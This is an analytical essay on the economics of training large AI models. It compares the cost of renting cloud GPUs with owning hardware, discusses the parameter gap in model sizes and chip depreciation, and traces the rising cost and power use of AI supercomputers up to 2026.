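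By Jones's figures, a renter who spent the whole £100 million on one run at GPT-3's price per FLOP would get about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 used more than twice that a year later. The figures don't give a similar estimate for bespoke machines, because Jones neither set an upper limit on budgets nor estimated how large a machine could get before failures stopped it.

In another reply on LessWrong, Jones wrote that Moore's law "is on its last legs" and that the historical speed-ups would soon be over. He expected some further gains from special-purpose chips and less precise arithmetic. Combined with his argument about prices, this implied that compute for renters would soon grow very slowly. He was too pessimistic about chips, at least for buyers, whose price-performance grew by a factor of 1.49 a year from 2023 to 2025.

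### Other ways to divide the same history

Epoch AI had already divided its data into three eras by how fast compute was growing. Its groups are almost the same size as Jones's but do not contain the same models.

| | Jones | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Do-it-yourself: 18 models | Before deep learning, to 2010: 19 models, doubling every 21 months |
| Second | Cloud, with a rise from about 2008: 74 models | Deep learning, from 2010: 72 models, doubling every 6 months |
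| Third | Bespoke, above a gap in model sizes: 14 models | Large-scale, from late 2015: 16 models, doubling every 10 months |

Epoch AI connects the faster growth after 2010 with deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and with GPUs. Researchers had described using GPUs for machine learning by 2005, and by 2010 this was common for large models. In speech recognition, deep learning became the dominant approach between 2009 and early 2012. Deep learning and GPUs explain the faster growth at least as well as the cloud does, since a researcher could get the same speed-up from a graphics card in a desktop computer. We can't tell from the dates which explanation is right, because Epoch AI had only 19 models from the 58 years before 2010, found no sudden jump, and got nearly the same results when it set the start of the faster growth at 2012.

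The two divisions differ most on the third group. Epoch AI counts a model as large-scale if its compute was far above that of other models published within two years of it, and attributes the group to large corporate budgets. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, was the earliest such model. Jones classified models by their number of parameters, and no game-playing program had enough to qualify. AlphaGo Zero therefore belongs to his cloud period, although DeepMind's parent company, Google, owned the hardware.

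Epoch AI's boundary between large-scale and ordinary models is not firm either. The researchers, who said they were not confident in the distinction, first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. Lowering the threshold raises the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32, but changes their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. Still, the training compute of ordinary models, most of which Jones would place in the cloud period, kept doubling every six months until early 2022, with no sign that cloud prices were slowing its growth.

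### The gap in model sizes

Jones had no record of which developers rented computers and which built their own, so he inferred it from a plot of model sizes. The plot showed a clear gap between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. He assumed that the models above the gap were trained on custom-built machines, which had enough memory for more parameters.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, credited Jones with spotting the gap and examined it with more data. They placed it between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters. When they simulated model sizes growing steadily with random variation, a gap that wide appeared in about 1 in 100,000 runs. For language models alone, the probability was 2%. The gap is therefore probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the 1 in 100,000 figure suggests.

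Part of the gap also comes from the dataset including only the largest model from each paper. This leaves out Google's 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and the Korean company Naver's 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, which both fall in the gap. The gap narrowed from a full order of magnitude at first to about half of one by 2022, and Villalobos and colleagues expected it to disappear within a couple of years.

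Memory does matter at about this size, though not in the way Jones assumed. Smith and colleagues calculate that training with a standard method takes 20 bytes of memory per parameter, before counting intermediate results. A server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips has 320 or 640 gigabytes, depending on the version, which is enough for at most 16 or 32 billion parameters. A model of 50 billion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes, or two of the larger servers. A developer who can rent one server can rent a second, but must then split the model between them, and servers exchange data with each other more slowly than chips inside one server do.

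This is one of the explanations Villalobos and colleagues prefer. Splitting a model across servers takes skilled engineers and a lot of rewriting of code, whether the model has 30 billion parameters or 300 billion. Once a developer has covered that fixed cost, it may as well train a much larger model. Villalobos and colleagues were confident that the threshold exists, but not that crossing it costs enough to explain the gap. None of the practitioners they wrote to named it as a major factor.

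A similar threshold applies to running the finished model, because a single GPU can hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. Other groups that also wanted to make large models widely available went far beyond that size. Meta's OPT-175B, for example, needs 16 GPUs to run.

Villalobos and colleagues found the most support for an explanation based on competition with GPT-3 rather than on hardware. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text generally had to build something bigger, while everyone else worked on other problems with smaller models. Most of the later models below the gap were for other purposes, such as speech recognition or generating Arabic text, or tested new methods. However, an earlier tenfold jump in size, by the language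 model Word2Vec, left no gap, which weakens this explanation. They also considered whether rich companies trained the large models and poorer groups the small ones, but Google and Microsoft trained many models below the gap, and a difference in wealth would not explain why they avoided sizes within it.

### How developers trained the largest models

Jones did not list his 14 models, but they probably include several large models in Epoch AI's data that came out before his article. The developers of those models reported using very different amounts of hardware.

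| Model | Developer | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|
| M6-10T | Alibaba | 512 Nvidia V100s |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 | 800 GPUs |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 1,024 Nvidia A100s |
| LaMDA | Google | 1,024 Google TPU v3s |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 2,128 GPUs |
| Gopher | Google | 4,096 Google TPU v3s |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | Selene, a supercomputer with 4,480 Nvidia A100s |

Megatron-Turing is the example that best supports Jones's argument. Nvidia owned Selene, and its network of 850 switches suited the constant exchange of results that training requires. But Smith and colleagues list both Selene and a cluster on Microsoft's cloud as powerful enough to train models with trillions of parameters. The Microsoft cluster had the same chips and the same type of network, so by then a customer could rent roughly what Nvidia had built.

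M6-10T is the clearest counterexample to his argument. It has 10 trillion parameters, more than fifty times as many as GPT-3, and Lin, Yang and colleagues (*M6-10T*, 2021) trained it in about ten days on 512 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, renting those chips would cost less than $400,000. To save memory, they first trained a version in which all layers shared the same parameters, then gave each layer its own copy to train further. They also kept some parameters in the servers' ordinary memory instead of on the GPUs. The model is sparse, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests. A developer with a modest cluster can evidently train a model far above the gap.

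Google used 1,024 TPU v3 chips both for LaMDA, which is above the gap, and for BigSSL, a speech-recognition system below it. Later models further weakened the link between size and computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Llama 3.3 70B, at the upper edge of the gap, outperforms the original GPT-4.

Villalobos and colleagues rejected Jones's explanation mainly because most of the models, large and small, were trained on chips that cloud providers also rent out. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Selene contains the same A100s as Microsoft's cloud, so we can't tell from the chip whether a developer rented the machine or built it. They knew of some large models trained on supercomputers, including several Chinese ones. BigScience, an international research project, was training its 176-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay, a supercomputer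 open only to academic researchers. BigScience didn't need a corporate budget to use a supercomputer, because the machine already existed for other research.

Many of the others, including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, are cloud providers themselves, so they don't face a simple choice between renting from a cloud and building their own supercomputer. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, it uses the kind of chips it rents to customers, but it pays what they cost to own and run, plus any rent it gives up by not leasing them to someone else.

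## 2023 and 2024: how much more renting costs than owning

Independent estimates put the cost of renting at about 2 to 13 times the cost of owning when a machine is busy nearly all the time. The most detailed estimate for large AI models, from 2024, is about 2, and it leaves out some of the owner's costs. At that ratio, an owner whose chips are idle half the time saves nothing compared with renting.

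### The break-even budget

Anyone who knows the cloud premium and the fixed cost of building can work out a break-even budget. Let B be the cloud bill for all the computing a developer would do over the life of a machine. If the cloud premium is m, the same compute costs an owner B ÷ m. Building also adds a fixed cost F for design, extra staff, a site, and whatever the developer loses while it waits. Owning is cheaper when

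B > B ÷ m + F

which rearranges to

B > F ÷ (1 − 1/m)

| Cloud premium (m) | Saved on each dollar of cloud bill | Break-even budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 cents | 1.1 F |
| 4 | 75 cents | 1.3 F |
| 2 | 50 cents | 2 F |
| 1.5 | 33 cents | 3 F |
| 1.2 | 17 cents | 6 F |

The threshold rises steeply as the premium shrinks, because each dollar cut from the cloud bill covers less of the fixed cost. At a premium of 1 or below, building never saves money.

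If Jones meant his £100 million (about $130 million) as a cloud bill, that threshold is right if the fixed cost is $117 million at a premium of 10, $65 million at a premium of 2, or $22 million at a premium of 1.2. The fixed cost also grows with the size of the machine, so no single threshold suits every developer.

### What one chip costs its owner

The premium depends on how many hours the owner keeps the machine busy. The cost of a useful hour is

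owner's hourly cost = (yearly depreciation + yearly running cost) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

where depreciation is the purchase price divided by the years of useful life.

Epoch AI's 2023 price for an H100 is $30,000, while *AI Greenferencing* (2025), a study of data centres at wind farms, uses $25,000. Cottier and colleagues found that Nvidia's complete servers cost about 1.64 times as much as the chips inside them, and that the network linking the servers makes up about 19% of the price of a whole cluster. With those ratios and the $30,000 price, each H100 needs another $19,200 of server and $11,500 of network, for a total of $60,700. An eight-chip server would cost $394,000 before networking, within the range of $300,000 to $600,000 that *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives for 2024.

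A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to Lyceum Technology, a cloud company quoting Nvidia's specification. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs average 75% of their maximum power, and that cooling and power distribution add another 25% in data centres other than those of the largest companies. Each chip then uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $1,570 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) puts three years of electricity for 10,000 H100s at a little over $45 million, or about $1,500 per chip per year.

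The cost of the building is the least well supported input, but doubling it would add only 7 cents to the cost of a chip-hour. I assumed a round $10 million per megawatt of servers, spread over 20 years, which comes to about $640 per chip per year. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) uses the same lifespan for the cooling system of the supercomputer Jean Zay.

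Over a five-year life, the chip loses $12,150 of value a year and costs $2,210 a year to power and house. That comes to $1.64 an hour if the chip runs constantly, $2.05 at 80% utilisation and $3.28 at 50%. The next table varies the useful life and shows the utilisation at which owning costs the same as renting. The highest of the table's three rental prices, $11.06, is Google's list price in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

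| Useful life | Owner's hourly cost at 80% utilisation | Break-even utilisation, rent $2 | Rent $4 | Rent $11.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.20 | None | 64% | 23% |
| 4 years | $2.48 | 99% | 50% | 18% |
| 5 years | $2.05 | 82% | 41% | 15% |
| 6 years | $1.76 | 70% | 35% | 13% |

Owning a chip is cheaper than renting one at Google's list price, even if the chip is in use only a quarter of the time. At a rental price of $2 an hour, owning is cheaper only if the chip has a long useful life and is in use almost all the time.

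These figures leave out staff, repairs and the cost of borrowing. Interest at 8% on the hardware's average value of about $30,000 would add $2,430 a year. For the five-year chip, that would raise the break-even utilisation at a $2 rent from 82% to 96%, a level few owners can expect to reach.

### Owned and rented training runs compared

Cottier and colleagues made this comparison for real training runs. They started with 276 of the 796 notable models in Epoch AI's database, those that had compute estimates and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They then kept the 41 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices, covering 24 kinds of hardware.

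They estimated costs in three ways. The first adds the amortised cost of chips, servers and networking to the cost of electricity. Google does not sell its TPUs, so they had to estimate the hardware cost from what such a chip might cost to make and what a GPU of equal performance would sell for. For the TPU v4, those figures are about $2,200 and $12,100, and their estimate is $5,200. The second method multiplies the chip-hours of a run by a rental price, and they could apply it to 36 models. The third adds the pay of research staff and the compute for experiments and failed attempts, and covers only GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

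The rental method gave costs about twice as high as the owner's method on average. Gemini Ultra cost $30 million and GPT-4 cost $40 million by the owner's method. The owner's cost grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and the growth rate rises to about 2.9 without models trained on TPUs. Cottier and colleagues calculated that a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027 if the trend held. The most expensive run in July 2026 would have cost about $740 million on that path, well above Poleg's figure of roughly $400 million for the most expensive known run.

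Chips made up 44% of the owner's cost on average, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%. When Cottier and colleagues counted the whole development of a model, research staff took a large share:

| | Share of development cost, four models |
|---|---|
| Research staff, including shares in the company | 29% to 49% |
| Computing hardware | 47% to 64% |
| Electricity | 2% to 6% |

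Researchers cost the same whether their employer rents or owns its machines, so a cloud premium of 2 would raise the cost of developing one of these models by only 51% to 71%. Staff made up the largest share of development cost for Gemini Ultra, at 49%, partly because Google's own chips cost it relatively little and partly because the Gemini paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues thought the estimate for Gemini's staff might be too high.

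The estimates for individual models are rough. For models trained on GPUs, the true cost could be between 0.3 and 4 times the owner's estimate. Cottier and colleagues found only two models with reported costs to check against. BLOOM, which BigScience trained on Jean Zay, cost about $1.2 million judging by its grant, which is closer to the owner's estimate ($0.8 million) than to the rental estimate ($2 million). But Meta reported $1.98 million for OPT-175B, which is closer to the rental estimate ($1.5 million) than to the owner's estimate ($0.7 million).

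### Why the factor of two is uncertain

The largest developers seldom pay list prices. When Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes, some were substantially below the published prices. The team therefore used the price for a three-year commitment as the closest to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter commitment. A customer who rents by the hour at list price pays more than twice the owner's cost.

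The owner's estimate, on the other hand, is too low because it leaves out the building, data-centre staff, maintenance and interest, and assumes that the chips are never idle. If they are busy 80% of the time, a premium of 2 falls to 1.6, and the break-even budget rises from 2F to 2.7F; if they are busy only half the time, the premium disappears.

Slower depreciation, by contrast, would raise the premium for renting. Cottier and colleagues count about 32% of a new chip's value as the cost of a full year's use, roughly what a three-year life would imply. With a five-year life, the yearly cost of owning the H100 described above, excluding the building, would fall from about $21,200 to $13,700. A rental price that was twice the cost of owning would then be about three times that cost.

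### Estimates since 2011

The earliest figure for AI was much higher. In 2018 Carey guessed that Google charged cloud customers ten times its internal cost, but he did not explain how he chose that factor.

Scientific laboratories have studied the question for longer, because they run their own supercomputers and have to justify the expense. *The Magellan Report on Cloud Computing for Science* (Yelick, Coghlan and colleagues, 2011), written for the US Department of Energy, found that the department's computing centres were typically 3 to 7 times cheaper than commercial clouds, with a full range of 2 to 13. Clouds save money mainly by pooling many customers so that machines are seldom idle. The department's centres already pooled the work of thousands of scientists and often ran at over 85% utilisation, so a cloud could save them little more this way.

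*Evaluating the Suitability of Commercial Clouds for NASA's High Performance Computing Applications* (Chang, Hood and colleagues, 2018) compared the cost of running the same programs on NASA's supercomputers and on two commercial clouds. Full-sized scientific programs cost at least 1.9 times as much on Amazon's cloud as at NASA, and 5.3 times as much on the cloud of Penguin, a smaller provider. A set of standard test programs cost 5.8 to 12 times as much on Amazon's cloud as at NASA. NASA counted all its own costs, including staff, electricity and a $30 million building spread over 30 years, but counted only the computing charges for the clouds, so the true gap was probably wider.

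Much of NASA's gap came from Amazon's slower network. Amazon's servers exchanged data at 10 to 25 gigabits a second and NASA's at 56 to 100, so programs that spread their work over many servers took longer on the cloud and cost more to run. AI training also needs fast connections, but developers could rent them by 2022. The NASA and Department of Energy ratios also come largely from ordinary processors, so they are a poor guide to GPU costs.

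*Financial Case Study on the Use of Cloud Resources in HEP Computing*, a 2024 study from Brookhaven National Laboratory by Misawa, Hollowell and colleagues, is more relevant because it compared machines with Nvidia A100s. It found that a cluster on Amazon's cloud cost about four times as much as the laboratory's own under reserved contracts. At spot prices, which buy spare capacity that Amazon can take back at any moment, it still cost more than 2.5 times as much, before counting any work lost to interruptions. Several of the study's assumptions favour owning. It assumed that the laboratory's machine would run at 100% utilisation for five years and that Amazon's price would stay the same throughout. It also left out hardware-support staff, and charged nothing for the building because the laboratory already had one.

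In July 2026, IntuitionLabs lists H100 rental prices from $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest providers. Owning the chip costs $2.05 an hour if it lasts five years and runs at 80% utilisation, so renting costs between 0.7 and 6 times as much. The comparison is rough because the ownership cost uses a 2023 purchase price, and because a cheap chip on a marketplace can't replace thousands of chips on one fast network. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates cloud providers, warns that two clusters with the same hourly price can have very different total costs for the customer.

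| Year | Comparison | Renting costs this many times as much as owning |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Commercial clouds and US Department of Energy centres | Typically 3 to 7, range 2 to 13 |
| 2018 | Google's public price and its internal cost | 10 (a guess) |
| 2018 | Amazon's cloud and NASA | At least 1.9 for full programs, 5.8 to 12 for test programs |
| 2024 | Amazon's cloud and Brookhaven, A100 clusters | 4 reserved, over 2.5 at spot prices |
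| 2024 | Largest AI training runs | 2 on average |
| 2026 | Advertised H100 rents and the worked example | 0.7 to 6 |

The methods behind the estimates differ too much to show a steady decline in the premium. Still, no serious AI developer now faces a tenfold premium, because anyone who needs thousands of chips for months can get a price far below the highest list prices.

Sellers' estimates favour what they sell. Lenovo, which makes servers, claims that a company running AI models at high utilisation recovers the price of its hardware in under four months. The H100 in the worked example would pay for itself after about eight months of continuous use at Google's list price, 22 months at a $4 rent and four years at $2. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, claims in *Should You Rent or Buy GPUs?* that renting is 50% to 70% cheaper over three years. Either result is possible, depending on the rent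 and utilisation assumed.

### How long a chip stays useful

In the worked example, extending the useful life from three years to six cuts the owner's hourly cost by almost half. This assumption also greatly affects the profits of companies that own data centres, and investors have been arguing about it since November 2025. The investor Michael Burry accused the largest technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of Nvidia chips over five or six years when new products arrive every two or three. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

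According to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*, a German article on the dispute, Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, while Amazon cut its own from six years to five. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that longer assumed lives for servers and network equipment added $2.6 billion to Meta's $60.5 billion of earnings in 2025.

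Chips rarely wear out within six years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Microsoft's cloud kept Nvidia's V100 in service until eight years after its launch. He also cites a US research cluster that replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Those rates are based on only six replaced cards, and the H100s had run for less than five months. But even several times as many failures would matter little compared with the value chips lose when newer ones come out.

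Second-hand prices measure that loss more directly. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running AI models on discarded GPUs, found that by March 2026 the A100 had lost 84% of its price, nearly six years after its release. The V100 had lost 99.4% in just under eight years. At the rate that Cottier and colleagues use, the losses would be 85% and 92%, which is close for the A100 but too low for the V100. A company that wrote off an A100 evenly over six years would have valued it at about 3% of its original price by March 2026, when it still sold for 16%.

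For the A100, at least, six years was not too long a write-off period. But Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early, which would mean that an even write-off overstates profits in the first years. *DumpsterCluster* suggests otherwise, finding that resale prices fall at an increasing percentage rate as chips age. Both can be right if shortages kept old chips expensive, but neither shows how well today's chips will hold their value when faster ones arrive.

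Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, objects that a chip can still work without having earned back its price. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), however, finds that new data centres typically recover their initial cost within a few quarters, which would require rents close to list price. At $4 an hour, the H100 in the worked example takes seven quarters to recover its cost, even if it is never idle.

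A developer that owns its machines can also move old chips to easier work. Jean Zay's GPUs do intensive computing for five to six years, busy 85% to 94% of the time, and then handle lighter tasks for several more years. An AI company can do the same by training on its newest chips and serving customers on the rest. A company that only trains models has less use for a four-year-old machine and should assume a shorter useful life.

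If Burry is right, renters benefit. A provider that expects a chip to last six years will accept a lower rent than one that expects three, and it bears the loss if the chip is obsolete after three.

### When renting is the better choice

Renting 10,000 H100s for a 90-day training run costs $86 million at $4 per GPU-hour. An established owner with plenty of other work for the chips pays $2.05 per GPU-hour, or $44 million. But a newcomer would first have to spend $607 million on hardware.

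A start-up with $100 million can therefore afford to rent but not to own, even though renting costs more. Many start-ups are in roughly that position. SemiAnalysis knows of several companies that spend over 80% of their initial funding on GPUs.

Uneven demand also favours renting. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) priced four of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at $16 an hour for a programmer's AI assistant. Paying for them around the clock for four weeks cost $10,752, more than the $8,785 bill for using a model on someone else's machines. Paying only for the 160 hours of a working month on a shared machine cost $2,560. The study is about running a finished model, but a research team that trains for a few weeks and then analyses the results for months has the same problem of paying for idle chips.

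NASA reached a similar conclusion about AI. Chang and colleagues found that commercial clouds could not replace its supercomputers, but they thought renting GPUs for machine learning might be economical because NASA would not have kept its own GPUs busy. US universities do not usually buy cloud services to save money, according to *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025), but the services are useful for sudden peaks in demand that a university's own machine could not handle.

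Renting is also quicker. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who want to use published AI models, recommends the cloud because it is cheap to start with and quick to deploy, but warns that long use of GPUs costs more there. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* estimates that companies evaluating new AI hardware need about three months to get a supplier's own test results and about nine to get reproducible results in-house. It argues that access through an existing cloud contract can therefore decide the choice. For a developer racing to release a model, the months spent waiting for a machine belong in F and may well be its largest part.

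Short rentals make more sense when chips improve quickly. If price-performance keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, a dollar spent on hardware three years from now will buy 3.3 times as much compute as a dollar spent today. A renter on a short contract can switch to new chips as soon as a provider offers them, while an owner must sell the old ones at a loss or keep finding work for them. A renter who signs for three years to get the lower price gives up that freedom and takes on much of an owner's risk, with no hardware to sell at the end.

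## 2019 to 2026: what dedicated AI supercomputers cost and how fast they grew

Developers with enough work to keep a dedicated supercomputer busy have been building much larger ones. Between 2019 and early 2025, the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the cost of their hardware grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. By late 2026, the largest known site had probably cost more than $40 billion, over 300 times the £100 million at which Jones thought building became worthwhile.

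### The record of 500 machines

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included a machine if it stood on one campus, had chips suited to training AI models, and reached at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. They searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists, and estimated cost and power where owners had published nothing. They measured growth using the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

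The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and nothing from Apple. The fastest machine in the dataset may therefore not have been the fastest in the world. Its top entry for June 2024 is a Meta cluster with 24,576 H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that a single Google site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s two months later.

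Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The true shift may be larger, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do. Companies lease many of their machines to others. The speed of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, compared with 1.9 for those of governments and universities. El Capitan, the fastest public machine in March 2025, was 22% as fast as xAI's Colossus.

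### More chips and better chips

In January 2019 the fastest machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast, so it was 57 times as fast as Summit.

The number of chips and the speed per chip also grew at about the same rate across the ten fastest machines, each by a factor of 1.6 a year. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by a factor of 1.38 a year at the same 16-bit precision. Chips in the largest machines improved faster because the owners buy the newest ones.

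Growth from Summit to Colossus averaged only a factor of 1.9 a year, well below the factor of 2.5 that Pilz and colleagues found. Summit is a misleading starting point because it was far ahead of most machines of its time. AlphaGo Zero distorted OpenAI's 2018 trend in a similar way, as its end point.

As chips improved, the cost per chip, including its share of the server and network, rose by about 19% a year, because hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and the number of chips by 1.6. Performance per dollar, found by dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost, improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in speed, measured in orders of magnitude.

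Supercomputer performance grew more slowly than training compute, and longer training runs made up the difference. The performance of company supercomputers grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, counting the faster speeds that chips reach with less precise arithmetic. The length of the largest runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 4.2 a year, which matches the growth in training compute for the largest models between 2018 and 2024.

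Throughout this period, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so machine size probably did not limit those runs. A company that wanted a much larger final run could have taken chips away from experiments and serving customers, though both would have suffered.

### What the machines cost

Colossus cost about 35 times as much as Summit. Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and passed the cost of the first Colossus with its first batch of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces the site's growth using satellite images, its cooling equipment and a stock-market filing by SpaceX.

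| Machine or site | Date | Chips | Power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, Oak Ridge | 2019 | 27,648 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 2022 | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| GenAI 2024a, Meta | June 2024 | 24,576 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| Colossus, xAI | March 2025 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
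| Colossus 2 | April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | At least 440,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |

Pilz and colleagues' cost figures for the first four machines cover only hardware and are in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 are capital costs, which presumably include the buildings. The power figures also differ in what they cover.

The $7 billion estimate for Colossus is rough. When an owner has not published the cost, Pilz and colleagues start from the price of the chips, add servers and networking in the same proportions as Cottier and colleagues, and subtract 15% as a discount for large buyers. With 200,000 chips at $30,000 each, this method gives $10.3 billion. An estimate of $7 billion implies a price of about $20,400 per chip. Epoch AI's article on lead times puts the hardware at nearly $10 billion. Pilz and colleagues expect the true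 cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases, and Epoch AI's figure falls within that range.

Epoch AI seems to estimate the cost of each site by multiplying its power by one standard rate, so its estimates cannot show whether one company builds more cheaply than another. Its *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives $31.2 billion and 824 MW for Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses, and its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives $39.3 billion and 1,037 MW for a site in Indiana. Both come to about $38 billion per gigawatt, as does Colossus 2, although New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips and the other two use Nvidia's. A Huawei site in China comes to almost the same figure.

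### Whether power has kept doubling

Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year. Colossus needed 300 MW in March 2025, so at that rate the leading machine would have needed about 850 MW by September 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 at that time was 946 MW, 11% more.

However, the 946 MW is IT power, which covers only the computing hardware, whereas the 300 MW includes cooling and losses in power conversion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts total power at typically 1.2 times IT power at the largest cloud companies' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere. Colossus 2 may therefore have needed 1,100 to 1,300 MW in total.

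Comparing the hardware alone is safer, because the two sources also give different figures for how much power cooling takes. Pilz and colleagues multiply the 700 watts that each chip in Colossus draws by 2.03 to account for the rest of the hardware, which gives 284 MW for 200,000 chips. They then add 10% for cooling and other losses. Doubling yearly from 284 MW gives about 800 MW in September 2026, so Colossus 2 was 18% above the trend. That gap could be estimation error, since Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time.

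By late November 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, about 30% above the trend. By then, IT power at the leading site had grown about 2.3-fold a year since March 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would have cost about $47 billion.

Computing power grew even faster. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s in November, more than seven times as many as Colossus had 21 months earlier, or growth of about 3.1 times a year. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year. Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held the record at some point.

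The record for sites may overstate how fast the largest usable machine has grown, because the chips available for one training run could be far fewer than a site's total. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. Colossus 2 serves the AI developer Anthropic and the software company Cursor as well as its owner.

### What a gigawatt costs

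Published estimates of the cost of one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity range from $35 billion to $60 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the lowest estimate, from the broker Bernstein, and Nvidia's own estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein puts each rack (a cabinet of 72 Blackwell GPUs) at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure.

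Foxconn, which makes servers for Nvidia, expects data centers using Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, to cost $47 billion per gigawatt. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, that includes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, an anonymous compilation, attributes a forecast of $5.2 trillion for 125 gigawatts, or about $42 billion per gigawatt, to the consultancy McKinsey.

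| Estimate per gigawatt | Computing hardware | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Blackwell | $20 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI, sites in 2026 | No split | No split | $38 billion |
| McKinsey, second-hand | $26 billion | $15 billion | $42 billion |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | $32 billion | $15 billion | $47 billion |
| Nvidia | No split | No split | $50 billion to $60 billion |

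In all three estimates that separate out computing hardware, everything else costs about $15 billion. The hardware costs differ, and are highest for the newest chips. Excluding the estimates from Foxconn and Nvidia, which sell into this market, the range is $35 billion to $42 billion.

McKinsey's figures break down roughly into $26 billion for hardware, $13 billion for buildings with their electrical and cooling equipment, and about $2 billion for the power supply. Within the hardware, the network would cost about $5 billion if it takes the 19% share that Cottier and colleagues found. Their ratio of server price to chip price would put the chips at $13 billion and the rest of the servers at $8 billion. Cottier and colleagues based these ratios on older servers, so the split within the hardware is less certain than the total.

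Pilz and colleagues use about $10 billion per gigawatt for the building. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, another anonymous compilation, gives a range of $8 billion to $20 billion. Its largest item is electrical equipment, at $4 billion to $8 billion, while the structure and the land come to $2.5 billion to $4 billion.

Some of the disagreement may also be about what counts as a gigawatt. Bernstein's figures imply about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, or 169 kilowatts each, while *GPU Cost per kW_IT* uses 120 kilowatts for the rack alone. If the gigawatt covers only the racks, it can power about 8,300 of them, which would cost $49 billion at $5.9 million each, close to Nvidia's lower figure. Bernstein instead says Nvidia was probably thinking of later, more expensive chips.

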